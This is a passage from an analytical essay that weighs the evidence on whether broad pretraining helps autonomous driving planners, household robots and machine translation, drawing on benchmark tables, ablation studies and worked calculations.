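In *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding other things equal. They connected different vision encoders to the same type of planner and trained each planner on the same driving data with the same schedule. One encoder was a vision-language model. The others had learned mainly from images, though at least one had also used captions.

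They tested the models on NAVSIM, which scores planned paths for safety, progress and comfort on recorded scenes where other road users don't react. The vision-language model scored 90.80 out of 100, and ViT-large, the best of the other encoders, scored 88.88. They then looked at the 279 scenes where these two models' scores differed most.

| Type of scene | Vision-language model did better | ViT-large did better |
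|---|---|---|
| Simple lane keeping | 37 | 55 |
| Junctions | 58 | 20 |
| Curves, merges and ramps | 23 | 15 |
| Work zones and cones | 12 | 3 |
| Narrow or unclear road edges | 34 | 10 |
| Hidden objects and dense clutter | 12 | 0 |

One would expect this pattern if general knowledge helps in complicated scenes and matters little when the car only has to keep its lane. However, the overall advantage depends on how Ang and colleagues counted. With a more conservative counting method and a lower threshold for a large difference, the two were almost even, at 159 wins to 153.

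The encoders also differed in more than general knowledge. The vision-language model was larger and had extra training on driving images with text and recorded paths. It gave the planner 2,800 tokens, while the vision-only encoders gave it a single summary of the whole image. A planner that receives more detail could do better in cluttered or narrow scenes even if its encoder had no more general knowledge. Ang and colleagues ran a control that limited both encoders' extra training to NAVSIM data, but the encoders still had different kinds of pretraining.

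If the vision-language model is mainly useful in complicated scenes, a car doesn't need to run it all the time. Ang and colleagues built a system that uses ViT-large by default and runs the vision-language model only when ViT-large's path gets a low predicted score, which happened in about 15% of scenes. The system scored 91.00, slightly more than the vision-language model alone, and cut the average planning time from 280 to 150 milliseconds.

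### Scores on rare events

Waymo's end-to-end dataset should be a better test of background knowledge, because Waymo chose rare scenes. They include people in uniform directing traffic, animals, flooded roads and emergency vehicles blocking the way. The test compares each model's planned path with three paths that experts rated out of 10.

At 25 mph or more, a plan can end up to 1.8 metres to the side of a rated path, or 7.2 metres ahead of or behind it, and still receive that path's full rating s. Beyond those limits, the score falls to

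s · 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the largest deviation divided by its limit. A plan that ends 2.16 metres to the side of a path rated 10 has d = 1.2 and scores about 6.3. The test uses the rated path that gives the plan its highest score, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never gives less than 4. A model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left therefore still gets 4 points.

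Xu and colleagues, *DriveMA* (2026) and Seo and Joa report these scores on the hidden test scenes:

| Model | Plans with a language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.780 |
| FROST-Drive | No | 7.856 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes | 8.079 |
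| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | Yes | 8.135 |

The top two models use language, but RAP is close behind. AutoVLA, HMVLM and Poutine all started from models in the same Qwen2.5 family, yet their scores differ by up to 0.43, far more than the gap between RAP and the leader. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also notes that results on this dataset vary more among models that use language. Differences in training explain at least part of this variation. For instance, Poutine's reinforcement learning used the test's own score as the reward, while AutoVLA's used closeness to the recorded path.

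Waymo's baseline illustrates how little pretraining can achieve by itself. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Flash, Google's general model, on this dataset alone, and it scored slightly below Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight model that uses three front cameras. They deliberately kept the baseline simple. It received one combined image from all eight cameras, with no earlier frames, and wrote no reasoning, so a fuller version might have done better.

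*NativeDrive* (2026) compares two multimodal variants of a driving model with a version that only plans actions. The better multimodal variant scored 0.11 points higher than the action-only version on the test scenes and 0.06 higher on the validation scenes. Experts deducted two points for a serious fault such as breaking the law, so a model would gain about 0.11 points by avoiding one such fault in every 18 scenes. This small gain may not come from general knowledge, since the paper suggests that the variant's strength may lie in refining the path.

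The smaller version of DriveMA, the model with language, had no larger advantage over FROST-Drive on strange scenes than over all scenes, although general knowledge might be expected to help most with the strangest ones. The dataset has a "Spotlight" group of difficult scenes that people chose by hand, many after Gemini had searched the logs for unusual objects. On these, DriveMA scored 7.251 and FROST-Drive 7.094, a gap of 0.16, compared with 0.20 over all scenes. This is only one pair of models, and FROST-Drive's frozen vision encoder may also carry over knowledge from pretraining.

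The dataset also mixes different kinds of difficulty. A driver needs to know something about police to follow an officer's directions, but may need only quick reactions when another car cuts in. Both events are rare enough to be included in the dataset. The experts could watch what other road users did next before rating a path, so some ratings may depend on facts that no model could have known at the time. Renz and colleagues also point out that there is no evidence that results from open-loop tests like this one carry over to closed-loop driving.

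### General models at Waymo

Waymo says vision-language models help in scenes such as a police officer giving hand signals at a collision. The car has to work out what the officer wants from both the signals and the surrounding scene, because the same wave could be meant for a different driver. Driving logs contain few examples of each combination of gesture and scene, while general images and text contain many examples of people directing others. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller ones for the onboard computer.

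Waymo also uses general knowledge to create training and test scenes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes the Waymo World Model, which Waymo built on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo then trained it to produce matching camera and lidar data for its own cars. Engineers can ask for "situations never directly observed by our fleet", such as an elephant in the road, a tornado or snow on a street lined with palm trees. They can also change the road layout, replay a scene with a different driving decision, or turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

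The World Model could supply some background knowledge without putting a general model in the car. But knowing how an elephant looks and moves doesn't determine what the car should do, so Waymo still needs a way to judge the car's response.

The announcement in February 2026 included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. In August, Waymo again described closed-loop simulation as critical, but gave no figures for the World Model's realism or its effect on driving. The announcement's examples included a flooded neighbourhood, and two months after the announcement a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. It is unclear whether the car's software had been trained on simulated floods, so the accident doesn't show that the simulator failed. A useful test would be to train one driving model with the generated scenes and another without them, then compare the two on real recordings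 of rare events that were in neither model's training data.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of broad pretraining would compare two networks of the same size and design, one pretrained on text, images and video of all kinds and the other only on driving images. Both would then train on the same driving logs, with the same cameras and planner, and pass the same amount of information from the vision encoder to the planner. Researchers could also give the second network extra training to match the computing spent on the first one's pretraining. The test would then measure whether broad pretraining is a better use of computing than more passes through driving data, rather than what it adds to a given set of logs.

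The researchers should run each network with and without written reasoning, to separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of writing an explanation first. They should also repeat the comparison with different amounts of driving data. The transfer law suggests that pretraining helps less as task data grows, so an advantage at 1,800 hours might disappear at 80,000. Recording the test drives after pretraining ended, in cities missing from the logs, would ensure that neither network had trained on them.

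The scenes should come in pairs that look similar but require different actions. Koopman's two stop signs, one fixed in the ground and one held by a construction worker, would make a good pair. A car that always waits or always goes would get only one of them right. Other pairs could differ only in position or speed, to check whether the pretrained network is simply better at perception. If a scene depends on a situational fact, such as a road closure, both networks should receive the same notice of it.

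*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends judging language-based models by their choice of path, their recovery from trouble and their decisions in rare cases, rather than by how plausible their explanations sound. This requires a closed-loop test in which other road users react to the car. In Nvidia's AlpaSim tests, other road users only repeated their recorded movements. The researchers also discarded incidents in which the car was more than four metres from its recorded path, because the reconstructed images become unreliable there. A scene in which the car should take another road would therefore be difficult to test.

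The test would also need far more scenes than the comparisons so far have used. Suppose pretraining raised the share of scenes a model passes from 81% to 84%, about the difference that Seo and Joa found for written reasoning. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with independent runs, each network would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.81 · 0.19 + 0.84 · 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 2,500 scenes.

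Running both networks on the same scenes would reduce this number, because some scenes are easy or hard for any model. But if only one scene in ten required background knowledge, and pretraining helped only on those scenes, it would have to raise their pass rate by 30 percentage points to produce the same overall difference.

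## Robotics: knowledge of objects, touch and homes

Suppose a household robot has to put away the dishes in a kitchen it has never seen. It has to recognise a colander and interpret "put away" as storing the dishes rather than throwing them out. It also has to grip a wet glass without dropping or breaking it, and find the cupboard where this household keeps its glasses.

Web text and images are full of background knowledge about what things are and what people usually want. How things respond to force is partly background knowledge, such as that wet glass is slippery, and partly situational, such as whether this glass is wet. Where a household keeps its glasses is situational. A robot could therefore learn everything the web can teach about kitchens and still drop the glass or put it in the wrong cupboard. Some robotics researchers have removed one source of data at a time from the same model's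 training, which comes closer to a fair test than most of the driving comparisons.

### Choosing among known skills

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none or can't use one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by letting the language model choose only from a list of skills the robot already had, such as "pick up the sponge". Their system, SayCan, combines two estimates. The language model estimates p(ℓ | i), the probability that the skill with description ℓ is a useful next step for instruction i. A separate network estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete that skill from its current state s. The robot then picks the skill with the largest product:

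p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i).

To use invented numbers, the language model might score "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the chance of success might be 0.05 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot goes to look for a sponge. SayCan adds this step to the text the language model reads and repeats the process until it selects "done".

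Ahn and colleagues at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots tested SayCan on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. Taking feasibility into account nearly doubled performance. Swapping in a better language model also improved the robot's performance without new robot data, so text was supplying knowledge of which steps a request involves. The movements all came from 551 skills involving 17 objects, which the researchers had defined and trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. The language model could only choose among these skills, so training it on more text about mopping wouldn't have enabled the robot to mop.

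A year later, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, combined the language model and the skills in one network. They trained a vision-language model on both web data and robot demonstrations, and wrote the robot's movements as text tokens so that the network could output either a sentence or a movement. The robot could then deal with objects and instructions that its demonstrations lacked. For example, it could choose a rock as an improvised hammer. But the web data didn't teach it new motions, such as swinging the rock. It could pick the rock up because its demonstrations included picking things up.

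### Removing web data or other robots' data

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in homes it did not train in. The model controls wheeled robots with two arms, simple two-fingered grippers and four cameras. The company had about 400 hours of data from these robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. These data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from robot arms fixed in place in other homes, laboratory robots doing other tasks, written labels for the steps of a task, and web images with captions, questions or marked objects.

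Like SayCan, π0.5 chooses a step before it moves, but a single network does both. Given the request "put the dishes in the sink", it might first write "pick up the cup" and then produce the movements for that. If o is what the robot observes, ℓ the request, ℓ̂ the step and a the movements, the model factorises as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The request affects the robot's movements only by influencing which step the robot chooses. Web data could therefore improve that choice without teaching the robot anything about moving its arms.

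Black and colleagues measured what each data source contributed by training versions of the model without it. In mock homes, they tested how well these versions put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and how well they made a bed. Removing the data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots made the model significantly worse, and removing both made it worse still. Removing the web data made no significant difference on these tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking out a named object from a category missing from its robot data. It also affected how well the model chose steps.

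This fits RT-2's results. Web data helps a robot work out what a thing is and what to do next, while data from other robots helps it carry out the action. But the test understates the importance of general knowledge, because every version started from a vision-language model already trained on web data, and Black and colleagues removed only the extra web data they mixed in later. They also ran only 10 trials per task. If each trial either passed or failed, and about 80% passed, the standard error of the difference between two versions with 40 trials each would be √(2 · 0.8 · 0.2 / 40), or about 9 percentage points. Their graded scores probably vary less, but the test could still have missed a modest benefit.

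Black and colleagues also varied the number of places in the household data from 3 to 104, while holding the number of different examples constant. Performance in new homes generally improved with more places. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. But without the other data sources, even a model trained in the test homes did significantly worse.

These are the company's own results. They suggest that a few hundred hours of household demonstrations aren't enough by themselves, but they don't show what 40,000 hours would do. Much of the other data that helped was also fairly close to household work. The fixed arms worked in homes too, and some of the laboratory robots put dishes in bins, though others ground coffee beans. The results therefore support collecting related robot data more than they support relying on general knowledge.

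A newer model from another group did well without other robots' data when tested on the tasks it was trained on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, tested their WLA-0 on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. It completed 92.9% of trials in tidy scenes and 90.0% in scenes with random changes, compared with 82.7% and 76.8% for π0.5. Yang and colleagues trained it on 550 demonstrations of each task, or 27,500 in total. Other robots' data may add little when demonstrations of the right task are this plentiful, but a family can't supply 550 demonstrations of everything it wants done.

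### What one robot can learn from another

It isn't obvious why data from an arm bolted to a table should help a wheeled robot make a bed, but perhaps the two share something very general about how controlled machines move. In *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this idea by pretraining a network on made-up mathematical problems that involved no robots.

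One kind of problem was a random linear system, in which the state x changes according to

x_(t+1) = A · x_t + b_a + noise.

Here A makes each part of the state decay slowly, and b_a is the push from action a. The other kinds were random planning problems and random one-step choices. After this pretraining, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed, gave it about 1,000 state-action pairs from a recording of a real robot, and had it predict the actions at other moments. The recordings came from a robot arm, a car, a four-legged robot and a pair of multicopters.

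The network picked the right action out of 64 about 17% of the time, compared with 1.6% for chance and 4% for a network pretrained on generic tables of data. Training on linear systems alone worked as well on the real-robot data as training on all three kinds of problem. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues suggest that the network mainly learned that states and actions change smoothly over time. This regularity is real but limited, and exploiting it may not help a robot act. In the driving experiments by de Haan and colleagues, networks that relied on the similarity between successive moments predicted recordings well but drove badly. The new study mostly tested prediction and never put the network in control of a robot.

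Networks trained on the task itself still performed better on it. In simulation, a network trained on three tasks predicted 83% of actions correctly on those tasks, compared with 55% for the network trained only on abstract problems. On tasks that were new to both, the task-trained network predicted 27% correctly and the other 61%. The pattern was similar on robot data, where a network trained on some datasets fell to about chance on the rest. The researchers caution that their networks were small and that larger ones trained on many robots transfer better.

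They also expected abstract pretraining to give a network a head start when they fine-tuned it on a particular robot. It helped when they had very little data, but on some datasets a network trained from scratch overtook the pretrained one after 1,000 to 5,000 samples, or about two to eight minutes of recording at ten samples a second. A small amount of robot data can therefore replace general knowledge of smooth motion. π0.5 probably learned something more specific from the other robots in its training data, such as how to close a gripper on a plate.

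### Touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks most of this data leaves out what matters for skilled hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that companies are spending huge sums on training humanoid robots that will not become dexterous. Figure and Tesla, for example, have announced plans to train their robots largely on videos of people using their hands. He objects that a video records how a hand moves but not what it feels.

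He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also have sensors that detect stretch and force.

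The films give some support to either side. The woman had learned to handle matches when her sense of touch was normal, and she could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand, so a robot that has never had touch data might do much worse. But she did light the match, and taking four times as long may be acceptable for a robot that has all afternoon to tidy a kitchen.

Brooks's other argument is historical. Neural networks have succeeded at recognising speech, labelling images and writing text, and he points out that each of these fields began with a good way of recording its data. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras and writing likewise preserve what a distant viewer or reader needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back. Three successes are a small basis for a general rule, but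 the lack of such a method does explain why robot companies have so much video and so little touch data.

In an interview with The Robot Report, the roboticist Ken Goldberg discusses a "100,000-year data gap" between the amount of text available to language models and the amount of physical data available to robots. Companies could reduce this gap by recording far more data. Brooks objects to the kind of data, however, and if he is right, a hundred times as much video would barely improve the robot's dexterity.

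A simple calculation shows what a camera can miss. When two fingers hold a glass from the sides, friction supports its weight only if

2 · μ · N ≥ m · g,

where N is the force from each finger, μ the friction between finger and glass, m the mass and g the strength of gravity. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 when the glass is dry and 0.2 when it is wet, each finger has to press with about 2.9 newtons in the first case and 7.4 in the second. On video, the two grips could look the same.

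The robot might still manage without information about the friction. If every glass in the house can withstand 10 newtons, the robot can always grip with 8. It needs to detect slipping only when a firm grip would crush the object, as it might with a ripe peach. Sight can also help, since a wet glass often looks wet and a slipping one moves. A robot that can measure how far its gripper has closed also has a crude substitute for touch, because a gripper that stops while still six centimetres open has probably caught something.

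Robot developers have made some progress with these substitutes. Black and colleagues list camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers as inputs for π0.5, with no touch sensors, yet in the company's own tests the robot hung up towels and made beds. In *Entangle*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used cameras and joint positions, and trained a two-armed robot to copy tasks from short videos of people. In their own tests on six new tasks, the robot's average score rose from 40.8 to 83.5 out of 100 as they increased the training data tenfold. The robot needed a tenth to a quarter of the data to learn which object to move and where, but at least half to learn to wring a towel with both hands.

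The towel result appears to be evidence against Brooks, though the scoring was generous. The robot averaged 76, and a run that did everything except fold and twist the towel would still score 70. However, runs with no progress scored zero and a weaker version of the model averaged 7, so the scorers can't have given 70 points to every robot that lifted the towel.

These results may not contradict Brooks. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that people teaching a robot by remote control usually get no force feedback from its wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and work to a precision of one to three centimetres. Holson adds that this is enough to fold towels and T-shirts, and π0.5's tasks are similar. A better test would use Holson's harder examples, such as turning a shirt sleeve the right way out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter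 off the robot's own hand. If a robot could learn those from video and joint positions alone, Brooks would be wrong about what data dexterity needs.

His argument also isn't that demonstrations can never contain touch. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces on their joints, while touch sensors in the robot hand record each contact. Demonstrations like these would contain some of what video leaves out, though they cost more than filming people in their kitchens. (Brooks has an interest here too, since his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.)

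Past touch data could teach a robot how slipping feels and how to respond. But even perfect data wouldn't show whether a particular glass is wet now, so the robot would still need a sensor that detects slipping while it holds the glass.

### Where this household keeps its glasses

General knowledge can shorten a robot's search but not eliminate the need to search. If a kitchen has eight cupboards and a robot has no idea which one holds the glasses, it will open 4.5 on average to find them. If it knows that people usually keep glasses near the sink, it might give one cupboard a 60% chance and divide the rest equally among the other seven. Opening the likely one first reduces the average to 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 5 = 2.6. If somebody tells the robot where the glasses are, it opens only one.

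Huang and colleagues describe several sources of this information. An earlier visit can reveal places outside the robot's current view, a correction can change how it does a task, and handling an object can reveal its friction. They sort the ways of using the information into four families. The robot can feed it directly to the network that produces movements, use it to adapt a demonstrated motion to the objects' new positions, use it to predict what will happen next and act on the prediction, or use it to choose among skills and programs. SayCan could do something like the last of these if somebody added the contents of the cupboards to its instructions.

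A household robot has to remember what it has done, just as a packing robot has to know which parts are already in place. Yang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks in which the right action depends on earlier steps. π0.5 completed 5.5% of trials on average, while WLA-0, which writes down each step it takes and reads the list before choosing the next one, completed 56.5%. Without training in writing these steps, WLA-0 completed 17.3%. On a button-pressing task, the difference was 74% against 1%. Each model trained on demonstrations of the task it faced, so π0.5's failures weren't due to an unfamiliar task.

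### Copying a task from one video

People also have preferences that would be tedious to put into words, such as how to fold the towels. Entangle lets them show the robot instead. It is a world-action model, meaning it predicts both the next camera images and the robot's next movements. During a task, its weights stay fixed, and it receives the current images and a short window of a human video, with no written instruction. It plans 2.4 seconds of movement, carries out some or all of it, moves the window forward and plans again.

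To train it, Xiang and colleagues needed videos of people that matched recordings of robots moment by moment. They made 21,269 such pairs. For about a quarter of them, people watched a robot recording and copied the robot's movements in sync. For the rest, the researchers used image and video generators to replace the robot's arms with human hands.

A network could still learn to ignore the human video, because the first camera image often gives away the task. This is like the driving network that watched the brake light instead of the road. Xiang and colleagues therefore added a training term that compares different runs of the same task:

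loss = −log [ e^(−d_v/τ) / Σ_j e^(−d_j/τ) ],

where d_v is the distance from the predicted movements to those of the run that matches the video, the d_j are the distances to all the runs of that task in the training batch, including that one, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose there are two runs, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. A path midway between them gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and the loss falls towards zero as the path approaches the one in the video. Without this term, the robot tended to take an average path and hit the obstacle. Its score on that task fell from 62 to 20.

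The tests used six tasks whose goals and full procedures were missing from the training data, with 10 trials of each. For comparison, Xiang and colleagues trained another version on mismatched pairs, in which the human video came from a different run of the same task.

| Task shown in the video | Matched videos | Mismatched videos |
|---|---|---|
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 92 | 76 |
| Trace letters with a computer mouse, then click it | 96 | 26 |
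| Fold and wring a towel | 76 | 7 |
| Put objects in unusual places | 91 | 35 |
| Sweep a block into a dustpan with a cup | 84 | 66 |
| Reach a cup through a particular opening | 62 | 38 |
| Average | 83.5 | 41.3 |

The unusual places are the most relevant to a household. The robot had to put a pen in a dustpan and lay a brush on top of the pen holder. General knowledge would suggest the opposite, so the robot could only have learned these places from the video. However, the scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. A robot that swept with the cup and did everything else right, but left the block on the table, would still get 90.

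In simulation, after further training on 43 RoboTwin tasks, Entangle completed 69.5% of trials on seven others, while a version trained and tested without the human video completed 46.2%. The video made almost no difference when the goal was obvious from the scene. With bread and a basket on the table, the success rate was 90% with the video and 93% without it. When the robot had to stack three coloured blocks in a set order, the video raised its success rate from 2% to 70%. The version without the video apparently had no written instruction either, so it couldn't have known the order. The comparison therefore shows that it helps to tell the robot what to do, but not whether a video works better than a written instruction.

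Xiang and colleagues give no score for altered scenes, only individual examples. In one, a robot that had watched somebody sweep with a brush and dustpan used a banana to sweep a wooden block into a cardboard box. They accept that this needs more measurement. The examples show that such transfer is possible but not how often it works, since a robot that failed nine times out of ten could still produce a good video. Homes differ in the same ways as the altered scenes, so the lack of a score is a serious gap in the evidence.

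In another example, the robot watched a video of a person passing a pen from one hand to the other and putting it in a holder. The robot then made the same motions, even though the table in front of it was empty. The researchers present this as evidence that the robot follows the video, and it is. It is also a reason for caution about leaving such a robot alone in a kitchen, where someone may have moved the object it is meant to handle.

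### Rehearsing, and remembering the result

A demonstration from one kitchen doesn't show what will happen in another. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*, cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model, did no better with a demonstration from a different layout than with no demonstration. In their own system, a general model with fixed weights reads one demonstration, practises the task in a simulator and writes notes on what worked, which might be approaching a handle from the left and grasping it in the middle. The model reads these notes when it does the task in new scenes.

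In the researchers' tests on the 50 RoboTwin tasks, the system succeeded 83.4% of the time with one demonstration per task. The best trained model they compared it with succeeded 61.7% of the time with 50 demonstrations per task. But the system also had substantial help during practice, when the simulator supplied a diagnosis of each failure from information that a real robot wouldn't have.

More varied demonstrations can also close much of this gap. Fang and colleagues point out that Fast-WAM, when trained only on demonstrations in tidy scenes, fell from 77.8% to 1.9% when the simulator changed the scenes at random. Yang and colleagues report 91.8% for Fast-WAM in randomly changed scenes, after training that included 25,000 demonstrations from such scenes. So demonstrations taught the model to cope with changes in appearance once enough of them came from varied scenes. Rehearsal achieved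 something similar with far fewer demonstrations, but it required a simulator of the task.

The notes also leave out where things are kept in a particular home, which a household robot would need to know. To keep the notes useful in any scene, a program rejects those that contain coordinates or identify a particular scene. The notes can describe how to take a glass by its sides, but "the glasses are in the cupboard left of the sink" belongs in a separate record for each home. That record will go out of date. If the family moves its glasses, the robot in the earlier example will open the wrong cupboard first and then search the other seven, opening five on average instead of one. Huang and colleagues note that a retained correction helps only while the conditions behind it still hold, so the robot needs to update its record when it finds the glasses somewhere else.

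## Language: world knowledge learned from text

General knowledge helps a car or a robot only if it affects how the machine moves. Translation allows a simpler comparison, because both the task and most of the knowledge it requires can be written as text. Its task-specific data consists of sentences paired with their translations. Researchers were already arguing in the 1950s about whether a machine could translate well without world knowledge.

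### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagines a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and nearly every other language has different words for these. The story doesn't mention sizes, but readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claims that no "existing or imaginable" program would enable a computer to make this choice.

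Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. More of the story about John would not tell a program the size of a pen. Nearby words can serve as a proxy for such knowledge, but the simplest version of this method fails on one of Bar-Hillel's examples. A program that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

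Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same. He concluded that a machine would need a human editor to match a qualified translator, even if sentences like the one about the pen were rare.

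Much of Bar-Hillel's argument applies however a machine gets its knowledge. The word "pen" is ambiguous, and the story doesn't make its meaning clear to a reader who doesn't know the sizes of the objects. But when he discussed giving a machine an encyclopedia, Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to supply the facts and design the method of inference. He was right that a program couldn't learn the size of a pen from the story about John, but he didn't consider that it might learn this from millions of other texts, in which toddlers sit in pens and clerks put pens in their pockets. Like Dreyfus's argument about relevance, his is weaker against a system that learns from data.

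Bar-Hillel might not have been persuaded. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which he attached this argument, has a section criticising the overestimation of statistics. Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with his critique. Masterman (1959) had already replied that a machine could produce "reasonably idiomatic" translation, a lower standard than Bar-Hillel had in mind.

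### Sentence pairs against general text

*DiBiMT* (Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of how well systems translate ambiguous words. Each English sentence contains one such word, often in a rare sense, and the test lists good and bad translations of it. For "shot" in "He poured a shot of whiskey", for example, the Italian word for a drop is good and the word for an injection is bad.

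*Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, 2023) used this test to compare dedicated translation systems against large language models, which learn mainly from general text. In the sentence "The horse had a blaze between its eyes," DeepL, a commercial translation service, translated "blaze" into Chinese as a flame, while BLOOMZ, a language model, correctly translated it as a white line.

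The table covers some of the systems and gives the percentage of ambiguous words each one translated correctly. The two language models in it were not fine-tuned for translation, but received five sample translations with each request.

| System | Main training data | Spanish | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | Sentence pairs | 36.8 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| NLLB-200 (largest version) | Sentence pairs | 61.3 | 48.0 | 68.0 |
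| DeepL | Sentence pairs | 63.9 | 58.4 | 76.6 |
| LLaMA 65B | General text | 60.8 | 42.5 | 63.0 |
| BLOOM 176B | General text | 65.5 | 61.7 | 38.1 |

BLOOM beat DeepL in Spanish and Chinese, which its developers had included in its training data. It did badly in German, which they had not deliberately included, and LLaMA had the same problem with Chinese. Knowledge of what a blaze is doesn't help a system that can't write the sentence in German. Sentence pairs are plentiful for German, and DeepL scored about 13 points higher than the best language model in that language.

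The data can't explain the whole gap between the models, because BLOOM has 176 billion weights and each OPUS model has 74 million. The general text probably also contained some translations. BLOOM's advantage was less clear on ordinary sentences. In a broader test of translation quality, NLLB-200 did slightly better than BLOOM in Spanish and worse in Chinese.

*DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to eight languages and 22 systems. GPT-4 averaged 71.1%, DeepL 65.7%, the best NLLB-200 version 57.8% and the OPUS models for single language pairs 36.0%. Gemma 2, a general model with only 9 billion weights, scored 69.8%, so a system doesn't have to be very large to do well.

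GPT-4's lead over DeepL is less certain than the scores suggest. They leave out translations that are on neither the list of good translations nor the list of bad ones, which were 25% of GPT-4's and 15% of DeepL's. Annotators had also used DeepL's output, but not GPT-4's, to extend the lists. Across all sentences, about 22% of GPT-4's translations and about 29% of DeepL's were on the bad list, while DeepL had slightly more on the good list. GPT-4's translations date from November 2023, and the field has since moved further towards language models. Most entries to the main contest at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation were based on them, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025).

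Training on sentence pairs still helps a model that has already learned from general text. Tower, a version of Llama 2 with further training on translation, scored 60.6% on the test by Martelli and colleagues, while Llama 2 scored 46.1%. The gain averaged 17 points in the six languages this training covered and 7 points in the two it didn't, Bulgarian and Slovene. Iyer and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a small language model, on pairs chosen for their ambiguous words. Its accuracy in Spanish rose from 49.8% to 63.3%, almost the same as DeepL's, and stopped improving after about 65,000 pairs. Similarly, in the Python experiments, a small amount of task data helped a lot after broad pretraining.

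Writers use some senses of a word far more often than others, so general text also has a long tail. Martelli and colleagues found that systems' average accuracy fell by about 35 points between the most common senses and the rarest. The drops for the ten best systems and for the others differed by only about 5 points. When systems chose the wrong sense, they chose a more common one more than three-quarters of the time. Bar-Hillel had warned that resolving the last 20% of the ambiguity would take many times the effort of the first 80%. One remedy is to use a dictionary to guide which training data to collect. *LexMatcher* (2024) reports that a model with 13 billion weights trained this way beat DeepL, scoring 59.1% in Chinese and 69.9% in Russian.

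Choosing the right sense of a word now seems to be much less of a problem, at least in English. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had models choose a word's sense from a supplied list. Systems trained on examples labelled for this task had scored between 79% and 83% for years, and the best language models now score about 95%. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Philippov and colleagues first corrected the test, changing 211 labels and removing 56 questions. Choosing from a list is also easier than finding the right word in another language.

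Philippov and colleagues then used leading language models to relabel the old training examples, and retrained three older systems on them without changing anything else. The retrained systems scored several points higher. Task records can hold general knowledge after a broadly trained model has added it, as with the explanations in Nvidia's driving data.

### Winograd schemas

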